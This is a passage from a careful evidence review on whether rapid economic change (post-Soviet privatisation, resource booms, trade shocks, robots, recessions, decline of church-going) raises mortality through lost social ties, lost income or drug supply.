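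Another common objection, which the World Bank's *Mass privatization and mortality* attributes to *The Economist*, is that Poland went through "shock therapy" without Russia's rise in deaths. But shock therapy covers several policies, and Stuckler and colleagues had separated mass privatisation from the freeing of prices and trade. Poland is better evidence against the broader view that any fast reform raises deaths than against their claim about mass privatisation.

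### Twenty company towns

Comparing towns within one country removes many of these problems. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compares 20 Russian towns that each depended on a single large enterprise. In ten of them, the state gave up at least 90 per cent of the enterprise's shares within two years. In the other ten, it gave up less than half in any two-year period. The researchers matched the towns on earlier conditions such as mortality, alcohol poisoning, health provision and wages. Interviewers asked residents about their parents, siblings and partners, which produced usable records for 12,086 men.

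By the end of 1998, 10.6 per cent of the men in the fast towns had died, compared with 9.3 per cent in the slow towns. After adjusting for age, education and occupation, men's mortality was 17 per cent higher in the fast towns. Mortality had not differed between the two groups from 1985 to 1991. It also did not differ between the two groups' relatives who had spent much of the 1990s living elsewhere, which makes it less likely that the fast towns simply had less healthy families. The estimates for women were of similar size but mostly not statistically significant, partly because fewer women died.

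Unemployment doesn't explain the gap well, since 13 per cent of men in each group of towns were out of work in the 1990s. Nor does severe poverty, which relatives reported for 2 per cent of men in the fast towns and 3 per cent in the slow ones. The enterprises had also provided housing, health care, meals, day care and holidays, but privatised firms stopped providing them. A man could therefore lose his clinic and his children's nursery even if he kept his job and his workmates.

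Marriage was the only close tie the study recorded. About 10 per cent of men in the fast towns had separated from their partners, compared with 8 per cent in the slow towns. Adjusting for marital status, drinking, smoking and poverty together reduced the excess mortality from 17 to 13 per cent. Even if broken marriages accounted for that whole reduction, they would explain only about a quarter of the excess, and drinking and smoking predicted death much more strongly than marital status did. But the adjustment is rough, because relatives described most survivors as they were in 2014 or 2015. The study also didn't ask about friends or workmates.

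The comparison also doesn't separate the speed of privatisation from its extent. A town where the state gave up 90 per cent of the shares in two years had privatised more, as well as faster, than a town where it gave up 40 per cent. Some slow towns may have caught up later, and others may never have. Male mortality was still 18 per cent higher in the fast towns between 1999 and 2006, though the gap should have narrowed if lack of time to adapt were the whole problem. This is only moderate evidence against the adaptation view, because heavy drinking and heart disease can outlast the shock that caused them. The study provides little evidence about simultaneous losses, because a large part of the workforce in each of the 20 towns depended on a single employer.

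### Vodka as a rival explanation

Bhattacharya and colleagues think the end of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol explains much of Russia's mortality crisis in the 1990s. The campaign began in 1985 and cut production, raised prices, restricted sales and punished drunkenness. By 1988, state alcohol sales had fallen by more than half. The campaign officially ended that year, but drinking didn't return to its old level until the early 1990s, just as communism collapsed. The campaign may therefore have postponed some deaths until the 1990s, while others reflected a return to the long-run rise in Russian mortality.

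To test this, they compared regions by how much people drank before 1985. In the heavier-drinking regions, deaths fell most during the campaign and rose most in the 1990s. Deaths from alcohol poisoning, accidents, violence and heart disease followed this pattern, while cancer deaths barely changed. Allowing for regional income, employment and privatisation made little difference.

Their estimates imply 2.15 million extra deaths between 1992 and 1995. By the paper's figures, deaths exceeded the 1989 level by about 2.11 million, so the estimate would account for the whole excess without economic collapse, though its margin of error is wide. Deaths that the campaign had merely postponed can't explain the whole increase, because by the same method it had prevented only 1.6 million.

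Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, reanalysed these data and found that the pattern came largely from Siberian and far-eastern regions with about a fifth of Russia's population. Elsewhere, heavier-drinking regions had higher mortality than the model would otherwise predict in only two years, 1994 and 1995. Those were the worst years of the crisis, so the finding weakens the alcohol account without refuting it. The link between fast privatisation and death in the 20 towns remained when they allowed for the campaign and the affordability of vodka. Lawrence King co-wrote the 2009 study and both later papers, so this was not an independent check.

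Alcohol and social breakdown overlap as explanations. Both sides agree that drinking was an immediate cause of many deaths. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how cheap alcohol became widely available while jobs, wages and public order were collapsing. As in Greenland, the death records don't show how much of the drinking was a response to what people had lost.

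### A larger loss with fewer deaths

Hungary, which had no equivalent of Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, lost more industrial jobs than Russia but suffered a milder mortality crisis. In *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis*, Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues (2021) found that male mortality rose more in Hungarian towns that lost more industrial employment. They found a similar link in Russia, where they had death rates only for both sexes together. Yet male life expectancy fell by about 1.5 years in Hungary between 1988 and 1994, compared with about seven in Russia between 1988 and 1995.

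This comparison is evidence against the view that only the size of the loss matters, if jobs are the right measure of that loss. They may not be, because Russian firms often kept workers on unpaid leave, so output and wages fell further than employment did.

Hungary privatised more gradually than Russia, but it also gave more support to people who lost their jobs. Unemployed Hungarians could receive 70 per cent of their previous earnings for the first six months, and benefits could last two years. In Russia, the average benefit in 1993 was 12 per cent of average pay, and in 1992 only 12 per cent of the unemployed had received any help. If the benefits explain the difference between the two countries, the comparison supports lost income over lost ties as the cause of harm. If the slower pace explains it, the comparison supports the speed of change. Scheiring and colleagues think both may have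 helped, and warn against treating their results as causal. The published version, *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (2023), presents industrial decline as "social disintegration", but the study measured lost jobs, not lost relationships.

### Boomtowns

In the post-communist cases, change was fast and incomes fell. Resource booms also bring fast change, but with rising incomes, so they can be used to test whether speed does harm even during growth. They are also closer than a national upswing to the sudden enrichment that Durkheim expected to raise suicide.

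In the 1970s, coal mines, oil fields and power stations brought thousands of workers to small towns in the American West. Sociologists developed the social disruption hypothesis from these cases. It holds that very rapid growth harms a small community even as it brings work. Jacquet and Kay (2014) review the proposed process in *The Unconventional Boomtown*. Newcomers arrive faster than the town can build houses or hire teachers and doctors. Long-standing customs and informal ties break down, and the quality of life falls for existing residents. Worse conditions then make it harder to attract workers and investment, so services fall further behind.

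Early studies reported rising mental health caseloads, but many had no comparison towns and few had measurements from before the boom. Caseloads can rise simply because the population grows. If a town grows from 3,000 to 6,000 people and its clinic's patients rise from 60 to 120, the share of people seeking help has not changed. If the newcomers are mostly young men living away from home, even a higher share may reflect who arrived rather than any change in the people who already lived there.

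The best long record comes from Delta, Utah, which grew quickly in the 1970s and had a severe bust by the mid-1980s. A 2005 study by Ralph Brown, Shawn Dorius and Richard Krannich compared surveys from those decades with one from the early 2000s. According to Jacquet and Kay, residents' quality of life and satisfaction with their community had nearly returned to pre-boom levels. Brown and his colleagues called this a cycle of boom, bust and recovery.

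Delta's recovery fits the view that fast change does harm because people need time to adjust. But the boom had also ended, which may be why the town recovered. Residents who disliked the changes most may also have left before the last survey. Jacquet and Kay report no separate result for friendships or social integration, so their summary doesn't show whether old ties had recovered or people had formed new ones.

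Satisfaction with a town is also a limited guide to how well its people are doing. In a separate survey, Utah State University's *Delta Wellbeing Survey Findings 2026* (2026), Delta residents rated their own wellbeing at 3.77 out of 5 and their community's at 3.35. A boom could lower people's opinion of their town without making their own lives much worse.

In other work that Jacquet and Kay review, Besser and colleagues found in 2008 that quality of life and social capital in small towns could depend as much on the sequence and balance of small shocks as on large ones. Location also matters. When gas drilling spread across northern Pennsylvania, workers who could not find housing in one town drove to the next, whereas the early theory assumed an isolated town that could not rely on its neighbours for services. The Pennsylvania case fits the idea that a shock is easier to bear when people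 nearby can help, although nobody has measured how much harm the nearby housing prevented.

### Births and marriages in the fracking boom

Fracking, which releases oil and gas by fracturing rock underground, set off local booms in the 2000s. In *Male Earnings, Marriageable Men, and Nonmarital Fertility*, Kearney and Wilson (2018) used these booms to test whether better prospects for men without a college degree would lead to more marriages and fewer births outside marriage. Wages and jobs for these men improved. Births rose among both married and unmarried parents, but marriage rates did not.

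The boom increased births, whereas it might have been expected to put people off starting families if rapid change mainly dissolved close ties. A birth also creates both a close tie and the role of parent. But the birth figures don't show whether the parents stayed together, or whether older residents lost friends and neighbours.

Kearney and Wilson contrast this with the Appalachian coal boom of the 1970s and 1980s, when marriages and births within marriage appear to have risen but births outside marriage did not. They suggest social context may have changed how people responded to higher earnings. Both booms brought money quickly, so speed alone cannot explain the difference.

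### Has anyone isolated speed?

None of these studies varies the pace of change while holding the total change constant. The Russian towns could come closest if researchers followed the slow towns until they too had privatised 90 per cent of the shares, and then compared deaths over the whole period. To separate the effect of having little time to prepare from the effect of many workers losing out at once, they would also need towns where workers had different amounts of warning but similar numbers lost out together.

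Speed may well make a loss worse, and the best evidence is the gap between the fast and slow towns. But the same gap would appear if privatising more of a firm did more harm, whatever the pace. The growth test has a weaker result. The evidence from Delta suggests that fast growth can make people less satisfied with their town for some years, but not that it damages their health or friendships. In both cases, the evidence that harm occurred is stronger than the evidence that it came from losing social ties.

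## What happens to places that lose their factories to trade or robots?

Imports and industrial robots affected some American towns much more than others, so economists can compare hundreds of local labour markets, whereas the Russian research covered 20 towns. Several of the American studies also include data on marriages and births, the closest thing in this literature to a measure of social ties.

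### Isolating a local shock

To study what losing factories does to towns, economists look for a national change that hits some towns harder because of what their factories already made. Simply comparing declining towns with thriving ones would be misleading, because ill health and heavy drinking can themselves drive employers away.

Take two invented towns, each with 10,000 workers, of whom 3,000 work in factories. In Town A, 2,000 of them make furniture and 1,000 make aircraft parts. In Town B, 500 make furniture and 2,500 make aircraft parts. Chinese furniture imports then grow by 20 per cent of the American furniture market, while imports of aircraft parts stay the same. A town's exposure is the sum, over all its industries, of

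industry's earlier share of local jobs × national rise in imports in that industry

Furniture makers are 20 per cent of workers in Town A, so its exposure is 0.20 × 20 = 4 points. They are 5 per cent of workers in Town B, so its exposure is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. Suppose that 400 of every 100,000 working-age people died each year in both towns before the imports arrived, and that the rate then rose to 442 in Town A and 412 in Town B. The rate rose by 30 more in Town A, which had three more points of exposure, so each point goes with ten extra deaths per 100,000 people a year.

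The towns have equally large factory workforces, so a general decline in manufacturing cannot explain the difference. But health in the furniture towns may have been getting worse anyway, so researchers check whether deaths were already rising faster there before the imports came. Imports might also have grown because American furniture makers were failing for other reasons, so researchers can use China's exports to other rich countries, which American failures should hardly affect, to predict the rise in American imports. They do the same calculation for robots, using robots per thousand workers instead of imports.

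Comparing the two towns can't detect effects that the imports had equally on both. If the imports also made people everywhere anxious, and that caused five deaths per 100,000 in each town, the comparison would miss those deaths. It would also miss any lives that cheaper furniture saved nationwide.

### Deaths after trade shocks

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2019), in *When Work Disappears*, applied this method to competition from China between 1990 and 2014. They compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that share a labour market, and used eight other rich countries' imports from China to predict America's. Exposure to Chinese imports rose by roughly one point per decade in the average zone. Each point lowered the share of men aged 18 to 39 who had jobs by about 1.5 percentage points, and the share of women by 0.9. Young women who lost work mostly went into education, while more young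 men were neither working nor studying.

Each point of exposure also widened the gap between men's and women's deaths in their twenties and thirties by 64 per 100,000 over a decade, from an average of 936. Drug and alcohol poisoning accounted for about 20 of the 64, HIV for about 22, and homicide for 14, though the homicide estimate is less certain. The gap in suicides did not clearly change. These figures don't show how many more people died in total, because they measure only the difference between men and women.

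Pierce and Schott (2020), in *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, studied a change in American trade policy that exposed some counties to more import competition than others. Fatal overdoses rose in the more exposed counties, specifically among white people, as local job markets worsened and more people claimed disability insurance. The result held after they accounted for state opioid laws. In an earlier version of the paper, they also reported more suicides but fewer fatal heart attacks.

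In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) followed deaths for 15 years after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994, comparing areas by their exposure to Mexican competition. In the most exposed quarter of areas, yearly mortality rose by 1.9 per cent relative to the least exposed quarter. Among men who were 25 to 44 when the agreement began, it rose by 8.9 per cent. The two groups of areas had followed similar trends before 1994.

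NAFTA removed American tariffs on Mexican goods gradually, over 10 to 15 years, and those tariffs averaged only about 2 per cent to begin with. Employment in the exposed areas fell slowly and deaths rose as it fell, so a gradual change can do harm if it ends enough jobs. The increase in deaths did not appear to fade over the 15 years, but jobs kept disappearing, so people who lost theirs early may still have adapted.

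Many of the people who died had probably never worked in the factories. People aged 65 or over accounted for about half of the extra deaths, and three-quarters of those were women, mostly widows. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that their children or grandchildren had lost jobs and could no longer help them with money. In a national survey, widows received twice as much from younger relatives as married women of the same age did. If this explanation is right, the job losses harmed widows because they relied on their families' support, not because family ties had weakened. Widows may also have lost visits and care from struggling relatives, but we can't tell that from the death records.

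### Closed car plants and new robots

A plant closure is easier to date than a rise in imports. In *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality*, Venkataramani, Bair and colleagues studied opioid deaths among people aged 18 to 65 in 112 manufacturing counties near car assembly plants between 1999 and 2016. They compared how these deaths changed in the 29 counties where nearby plants closed and the 83 where they stayed open.

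*Opioid Crisis and Labor Markets* (O'Brien, 2023), a talk by one of the researchers, puts the difference five years after a closure at 8.6 deaths per 100,000, or 85 per cent. That implies about 19 deaths per 100,000 instead of about 10. AJMC, a medical news outlet, reports that the highest rates after a closure were among white men aged 18 to 34, followed by those aged 35 to 65. Counties with little manufacturing showed no clear effect. However, the 29 exposed counties lie in only ten commuting zones, so a few badly hit regions could strongly influence the result.

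The age pattern is relevant to how closures cause harm, because many men aged 18 to 34 were too young to have worked long at the plant or made lifelong friends there. Venkataramani told Penn Today that a closure can affect "a person's view of how their life might be in the future". A 19-year-old who had expected to follow his father into the plant loses that future role, even if his income and friendships don't change.

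Robots are the closest case to AI-driven change. According to O'Brien, the number of industrial robots in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, which eliminated 400,000 to 750,000 jobs. *You have been terminated* reports estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 per cent.

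In *Death by Robots?*, O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022) used the same uneven spread of robots to study deaths. Mortality rose among both men and women aged 45 to 54 in places that gained more robots. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed, in proportions that varied by age and sex. In the research brief *Economic Opportunity, Drug Overdose Mortality, and Disability*, the same researchers attribute 12 per cent of the rise in overdose deaths over the period to automation. By that estimate, most of the rise had other causes, and how much drug supply contributed is disputed.

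Robots may do less damage outside the United States. *Does robotization affect job quality?* reviews American studies in which robots reduced employment and wages, and European studies with less consistent results. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* (2026) found that where robots had spread, factory workers' health was worse on all three measures, while results for people in other jobs were mixed. If robots harmed health mainly by breaking up communities, people in other jobs should have suffered more consistently.

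### Marriage as an outcome and as a channel

Trade and robots both changed family life. Autor and colleagues found that for each point of exposure to Chinese imports, the share of women aged 18 to 39 who were married fell by 0.95 percentage points, and births fell by 1.5 per thousand women. The share living with an unmarried partner also fell slightly, so cohabitation did not replace marriage. More children lived with a single parent, and more lived in poverty.

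Robots had a somewhat different effect. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, found more divorce and cohabitation in American regions with more robots, but no clear fall in the number of marriages. Births within marriage fell and births outside it rose, so the overall birth rate did not change. The gaps in income and employment between men and women also narrowed because men did worse. Anelli and colleagues think this made men less attractive as husbands.

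Autor and colleagues could test that idea because some factories employ mostly men and others mostly women. They split each area's exposure into the part affecting men's jobs and the part affecting women's jobs. The table shows the effect of one point of each type of exposure.

| Outcome | All factory jobs | Men's jobs | Women's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married (percentage points) | −0.95 | −3.57 | +2.03 |
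| Births per 1,000 women | −1.5 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Children in poverty (percentage points) | +0.6 | +2.1 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Men's deaths minus women's, per 100,000 over a decade | +64 | +190 | −77 (not significant) |

Marriage fell when import competition threatened men's jobs and rose when it threatened women's. If import competition broke up families by disrupting local life in general, both kinds of loss should have reduced marriage. Autor and colleagues explain the difference with the economist Gary Becker's theory that marriage offers a larger economic gain when one spouse earns much more than the other. On this account, lost earnings led to the change in family ties. A woman who marries because she has lost her own wage may not be better off, even though she has gained a family tie.

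Fewer marriages could still have contributed to the deaths, and their contribution can be estimated roughly. A fall of 0.95 percentage points means about 950 fewer married people per 100,000. About 1,645 of every 100,000 men in this age group died over a decade. If remaining single doubled that risk, there would be about 16 more deaths among 950 men, a quarter of the 64. To explain all 64, remaining single would have to make a man roughly five times as likely to die. Even a quarter may be too high, since a man who already uses heroin is both less likely to marry and more likely to die. But the calculation covers only marriage, and a man may also have lost his workmates, his union branch or his friends.

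Most of the fall in marriage had other causes. Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition explains 2.4 percentage points of the 16.7-point fall in the share of young women who were married, but 3.9 points of the 7.2-point fall in young men's employment.

*Decomposing County-Level Working-Age Mortality Trends in the United States* compares economic and family change more directly, using death rates from 1999–2001 and 2015–2017. Rising unemployment and shrinking manufacturing predicted higher working-age mortality. Growth in single-parent families also predicted it, but less strongly. Lost jobs help to create single-parent families, so this apparent evidence for the economic channel doesn't show how much of the harm passed through the family.

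People also mostly stayed where they were. Finkelstein and colleagues found no net fall in population in areas more exposed to NAFTA, and no clear change in the mix of ages and sexes. Autor and colleagues found that young men became a slightly smaller share of residents in areas exposed to competition from China. Deaths explain only about 14 per cent of that change, and some of the other men may have moved, gone to prison or become homeless. Any ties that weakened were usually between people who still lived near each other.

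### Did a safety net help?

The robot studies can be used for a version of the compensation test, because American states differ in how much help they give. They can also be used to test whether social capital, a loose term for a place's networks, associations and trust, acts as a buffer. The results below come from O'Brien's talk, except the last row, which is from the brief by Venkataramani and colleagues.

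| Local conditions | How robots' effect on deaths differed |
|---|---|
| More generous Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes | Smaller effect on overdoses and suicide |
| More generous unemployment insurance | Smaller effect on suicide |
| Higher minimum wage | Smaller effect on suicide |
| "Right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions | Larger effect on overdoses |
| More social capital in the county | Smaller effect on overdoses |

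Unemployment insurance comes closest to simply replacing lost income, and the evidence on it supports the view that lost income contributes to the harm. International Monetary Fund economist Brollo (2024) found that robots depressed wages less in states with more generous unemployment insurance, especially for less-skilled workers. The insurance seems to have given people time to find a job that suited them, so it may also protect their roles. For example, it could let a laid-off machinist wait four months for another machinist's job instead of taking the first warehouse shift on offer.

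Medicaid is harder to interpret because it can pay for addiction treatment, which may save a person's life whether they took drugs because of debt, boredom or loneliness. Lost insurance does not seem to explain the deaths after NAFTA, since Finkelstein and colleagues found no change in the share of people with health insurance. They did find more middle-aged people on Medicare, the public insurance for older people and many disabled people, and this may have replaced insurance from employers.

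The social capital result is the best evidence in these studies that social ties matter, though it is modest. Researchers usually measure social capital by things like associations and voter turnout, which reveal little about whether a laid-off man has anyone to talk to. Overdose deaths also rose less in counties with more graduates, who tend to live in richer places with other kinds of work. Neither policies nor neighbours were assigned at random in any of these comparisons. Two accounts of the research also conflict on the role of opioid prescribing. In the brief, robots had a larger effect on overdoses where doctors prescribed fewer opioids, while in O'Brien's later talk the effect was larger where prescription opioids were more plentiful.

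Cash alone may help less than the table suggests. Finkelstein and colleagues note that studies designed to isolate the effect of income on mortality tend to find little or no benefit, and some find that dangerous drinking and drug use rise after a payment. So if unemployment insurance saves lives, it may do so as much by giving people time as by giving them money.

*NAFTA and Mortality* (2026), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, proposes comparing the United States with other countries. It argues that if deaths did not rise in Canada's manufacturing regions, American social policy may deserve more of the blame than imports. Canada would be a useful comparison because it belonged to the same agreement, but the test would need Canadian regions that faced similar competition. Canada also differs from the United States in its health system, drug market and communities,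 as well as its benefits. Even a good safety net is unlikely to remove all the harm, since researchers have also found higher mortality among Danish men after plant closures.

### Why a recession can lower mortality

*Lives Versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) found that the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 lowered mortality, which suggests that losing work and income is not enough to raise it. For each extra percentage point of unemployment in a commuting zone, mortality fell by 0.5 per cent. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a fall of 2.3 per cent. The lower mortality lasted at least ten years, although the later estimates are less precise. Of more than 300 experts the researchers surveyed, half had expected the recession to raise mortality and only 27 per cent a fall.

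People aged 65 or over accounted for about three-quarters of the lives saved, although few of them had jobs. The air gets cleaner when businesses slow down, and the researchers estimate that this explains at least a fifth of the fall in mortality and possibly all of it. A recession can therefore hurt the people who lose their jobs while more of their neighbours survive. A fall in total deaths does not show that unemployment is harmless or that people were happier.

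Suicide also fell in harder-hit areas relative to less affected ones. This can be consistent with the long American record of suicide rising during recessions, because the local method compares places with each other. If the financial crash raised suicide by 5 per cent everywhere and a severe local slump lowered it by 1 per cent, the national rate would rise while the local comparison showed a fall.

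Trade shocks raise mortality while recessions lower it, and in the NAFTA paper Finkelstein and colleagues trace the difference to the kind of jobs that disappear. They divided the jobs lost in the Great Recession into factory jobs and all others. Losing factory jobs equal to one per cent of the adult population raised local mortality by 1.4 per cent, while losing the same number of other jobs lowered it by 1.1 per cent.

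Only about 15 per cent of the jobs lost in the recession were in factories. For each point of total job loss, mortality should therefore fall by about 0.7 per cent (0.15 × 1.4 − 0.85 × 1.1). About 80 per cent of the jobs lost to NAFTA were in factories, so the same calculation gives a rise of about 0.9 per cent (0.80 × 1.4 − 0.20 × 1.1). The paper's more careful version predicts a rise of 1.1 per cent, reasonably close to the 1.4 per cent that the researchers estimated directly from NAFTA.

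One possible reason is that factory jobs are less likely to return. A waiter laid off in a slump can often wait tables again when customers come back. When a town's only furniture factory closes for good, its upholsterers lose their trade as well as their jobs, and teenagers who expected to learn that trade lose the chance. This fits the idea of a lost role, but the calculation separates job losses by industry, not by whether they were temporary or permanent, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

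Finkelstein and colleagues found that lost factory jobs were associated with higher mortality whether prime-aged men or other people had held them, so factory losses are not worse simply because they fall on men in their prime. They also suggest that factory workers may have lost more because their jobs were unusually good, with higher pay, stronger unions and longer service. Long service also means years spent with the same people. Researchers could test whether losing the pay or the coworkers mattered more by comparing closures of plants that paid well but had high turnover with closures of plants that paid poorly but where people had worked together for decades.

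## Are deaths of despair caused by broken communities or by drugs?

Overdoses rose in American towns that lost their factories, and also in much of the rest of the country. The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who offer the best-known explanation, reported in 2015 that death rates among white Americans aged 45 to 54 had been rising since the late 1990s, while rates in other rich countries kept falling. In *The Great Divide*, Case and Deaton (2022) put the rise between 1999 and 2013 at 34 per 100,000. Deaths from suicide, drug overdose and alcoholic liver disease rose by 37 per 100,000 over the same years, enough to account for the whole increase. Case named deaths from these three causes "deaths of despair".

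The increase was concentrated among people without a university degree. Among white Americans aged 50 to 54 with no more than a high-school education, the death rate from all causes rose from 722 per 100,000 in 1999 to 927 in 2015. Among black Americans of the same age, it fell from 945 to 703.

### From lost jobs to early deaths

Case and Deaton (2017), in *Mortality and morbidity in the 21st century*, attribute these deaths to "cumulative disadvantage". It starts when people without a degree leave school and look for work. Each generation found fewer good jobs, which offer belonging, purpose and a chance of promotion as well as a wage. Poor prospects then made people less likely to marry, and more of them had children outside marriage. Fewer went to church. In *Deaths of Despair and the Future of Capitalism* (2020), they add the decline of trade unions, which had given workers bargaining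 power and often a social life. Pain and mental distress built up over decades, and some people turned to drugs or alcohol or killed themselves.

Case and Deaton think current income can't explain the pattern. Black and Hispanic Americans' incomes had done no better than white Americans' incomes, yet their death rates fell. In Europe, median incomes diverged widely after the 2008 financial crisis, but death rates didn't follow them. If the damage accumulates over a lifetime, higher pay today will take many years to reduce deaths. This theory is hard to test, because it would also fit the evidence if giving people money failed to help.

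Case and Deaton's argument counts against explaining deaths of despair by income alone, but good jobs and marriages provide roles as well as social ties. In a Princeton Alumni Weekly interview, *Anne Case \*88 and Angus Deaton*, Case said that many low-wage jobs lack the pride of belonging to a successful enterprise, which is mostly a loss of role.

### Who dies of these causes?

Glei, Lee and colleagues, in *Are employment and social integration more strongly associated with deaths of despair* (2024), compared social ties, work and distress in the same people. They used a national survey of Americans that interviewed 7,080 of these people in 1995–96, interviewed many of them twice more, and added some new participants. They checked death records through the end of 2021. Of the 1,706 people who had died, 74 had drugs, alcohol or suicide among the causes on their death certificates.

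The measure of social integration combines marriage, contact with family and friends, and attendance at religious services and other group meetings. Negative affect means feelings such as sadness and hopelessness, and economic distress reflects how people judged their own finances.

The results are hazard ratios, which compare the rates at which two groups die at the same age. If 20 in 100,000 well-connected fifty-year-olds die of these causes in a year, a hazard ratio of 3.42 means that about 68 in 100,000 poorly connected ones do. For the scales in the table, the ratio compares people one standard deviation worse than average with people one standard deviation better than average. For work, it compares each group with employed people. All the estimates adjust for age, sex and education.

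| Predictor | Hazard ratio, considered alone | Hazard ratio, with integration, work and negative affect considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Low social integration | 3.42 | 2.85 |
| Neither employed nor retired | 4.63 | 3.31 |
| Retired | 4.51 | 3.95 |
| Negative affect | 2.24 | 1.60 |
| Economic distress | 2.13 | Not included |

Weak ties and being out of work were each linked to a higher risk, even after the researchers accounted for the other. This is some of the best evidence that the two matter separately, but it doesn't show which matters more. With only 74 deaths, the margins of error are wide and overlap, running from 1.78 to 4.55 for low integration and from 1.71 to 6.41 for being neither employed nor retired.

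The small number of deaths also limits what the study can show about particular ties. Married people died of these causes at less than half the rate of unmarried people. Contact with family and friends and attendance at group meetings were also associated with lower risk, but religious attendance had no clear association of its own.

Illness could again explain part of the pattern. When Glei and colleagues adjusted for cancer, diabetes, heart and lung problems, and physical limitations, the link between integration and these deaths barely changed, the link with work weakened somewhat, and negative affect no longer predicted them. But they did not adjust for earlier addiction, which can lead people to lose their spouse, job and friends before it kills them.

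The weak result for distress counts against Case and Deaton's account less than it seems to, because up to ten years could pass between an interview and a death, and people with addictions often find it hard to recognise or admit distress. Social ties and employment are easier to report accurately.

Even if weak ties cause these deaths, they may explain little of the increase. Glei and colleagues estimate that 1.9 per cent of people with low integration die of these causes between the ages of 25 and 65, compared with 0.7 per cent of people with high integration. If everyone fell into one of those two groups, and the share with low integration rose from 24 to 34 per cent, overall risk would rise by about 12 per cent. The overdose death rate rose from about 6 per 100,000 in 1999 to about 32 in 2022 (Dasgupta 2026, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*). A decline in ties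 could explain a rise of that size only if something else had made weak ties much more dangerous.

### Churches and Sunday trading

*Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion* (Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom, 2023) studies a change that weakened social ties without closing workplaces. Many American states once had "blue laws" that banned most work and trade on Sundays. After a 1961 Supreme Court decision made these laws easier to challenge, many states repealed them, often because of a particular court case. Sunday shopping and work then competed with church.

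Giles and colleagues compared 24 states between 1969 and 2000. After a repeal, weekly attendance among people aged 45 to 64 fell by about 9 percentage points. Deaths of despair in this age group rose by about 2 per 100,000, from an average of 51, and the increase was clearest for suicide. If all the extra deaths were among people who stopped attending weekly, about one in 5,000 of them would die as a result each year.

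They then applied this estimate to the wider decline of American religion. Between 1986 and 1992, weekly attendance among middle-aged white people without a degree fell by 10 percentage points. By 1995, deaths of despair among middle-aged white Americans were about 5 per 100,000 above their earlier trend. If each 10-point fall in attendance causes 2 extra deaths per 100,000, religious decline explains about 40 per cent of that early rise. The painkiller OxyContin, which many researchers blame for starting the opioid epidemic, did not go on sale until 1996.

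The 40 per cent is a rough figure. The estimated fall in attendance after repeal could be due to chance, though the rise in deaths is clearer. The calculation also assumes that people who left church for other reasons were harmed as much as those who left when the shops opened. Much of the decline around 1990 seems to have come from moderates and liberals who disliked the politics of the religious right, and some of them may have been glad to leave.

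The deaths may also have had an economic cause, since repeal changed when shops could open and when people worked. Giles and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because an earlier study found that heavy drinking rose after repeal only among people who had been religious. But repeal also ended a shared day off, so family members who now worked different Sundays may have seen less of each other, whether or not they went to church. Any resulting harm would still come from lost social ties, though not through religion.

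Americans prayed about as often in the 1990s as before, so Giles and colleagues think that taking part in a congregation was what mattered. The Economist, in *Power of the pew*, concluded that the protection comes from personal connections and not from belief. The study doesn't go that far. Congregations also give money to members in trouble and discourage drinking, and discouraging drinking is closer to Durkheim's idea of regulation than to friendship. Still, few people lost a job or a trade because of the repeals, so the repeals are better evidence for the claim about ties than most studies of factory closures.

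### The case for drug supply

Many economists think the drugs themselves explain most of the deaths. Cutler and Glaeser (2021) think pain and economic distress explain part of the opioid epidemic, but that new legal and illegal drugs matter far more. They treat opioids as a harmful innovation that hurts people directly, whether or not they have lost a job or a friend.

States with strict prescription rules provide good evidence that drugs were the cause. Before OxyContin went on sale in 1996, a few states required doctors to prescribe strong opioids on special triplicate forms, one copy of which went to a state agency. Giles and colleagues note that these rules influenced where Purdue Pharma, OxyContin's maker, marketed the drug. In *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022), Alpert, Evans and colleagues found that these states received much less OxyContin than others.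 They had higher overdose death rates than other states before 1996, but their rates then grew more slowly for two decades. Broken communities are an unlikely explanation for this change, because communities would have had to start breaking down faster in 1996 in just the states without triplicate forms.

*Drivers of the fatal drug epidemic* (Ruhm, 2019) compared economic change with drug deaths across American counties between 1999 and 2015. Drug deaths rose more where the local economy did worse, but economic decline explained less than a tenth of the national rise, and possibly none. *The Opioid Epidemic Was Not Caused by Economic Distress* (Currie and Schwandt, 2023) also found little relationship between opioid deaths and current job prospects. Opioid deaths did rise some years later among generations and in areas that had faced poor job markets, as Case and Deaton would expect, but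 the effect was small compared with the epidemic.

Short economic slumps do have some effect on opioid deaths. *Macroeconomic conditions and opioid abuse*, which Ruhm co-wrote, reports that when a county's unemployment rate rises by one percentage point, its opioid death rate rises by 3.6 per cent. At that rate, even a severe recession that added five points to unemployment would raise opioid deaths by less than a fifth.

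Ruhm also argues that if people took drugs to relieve despair, they would have switched to whatever was cheapest. But according to UVA Today's *Why did America become so addicted to opioids?*, he found that prescription and illegal opioids killed different kinds of people. This is weaker evidence than the prescription rules, because people in despair may still need a doctor or dealer they know to get drugs, and a middle-aged woman with back pain is more likely to know a doctor.

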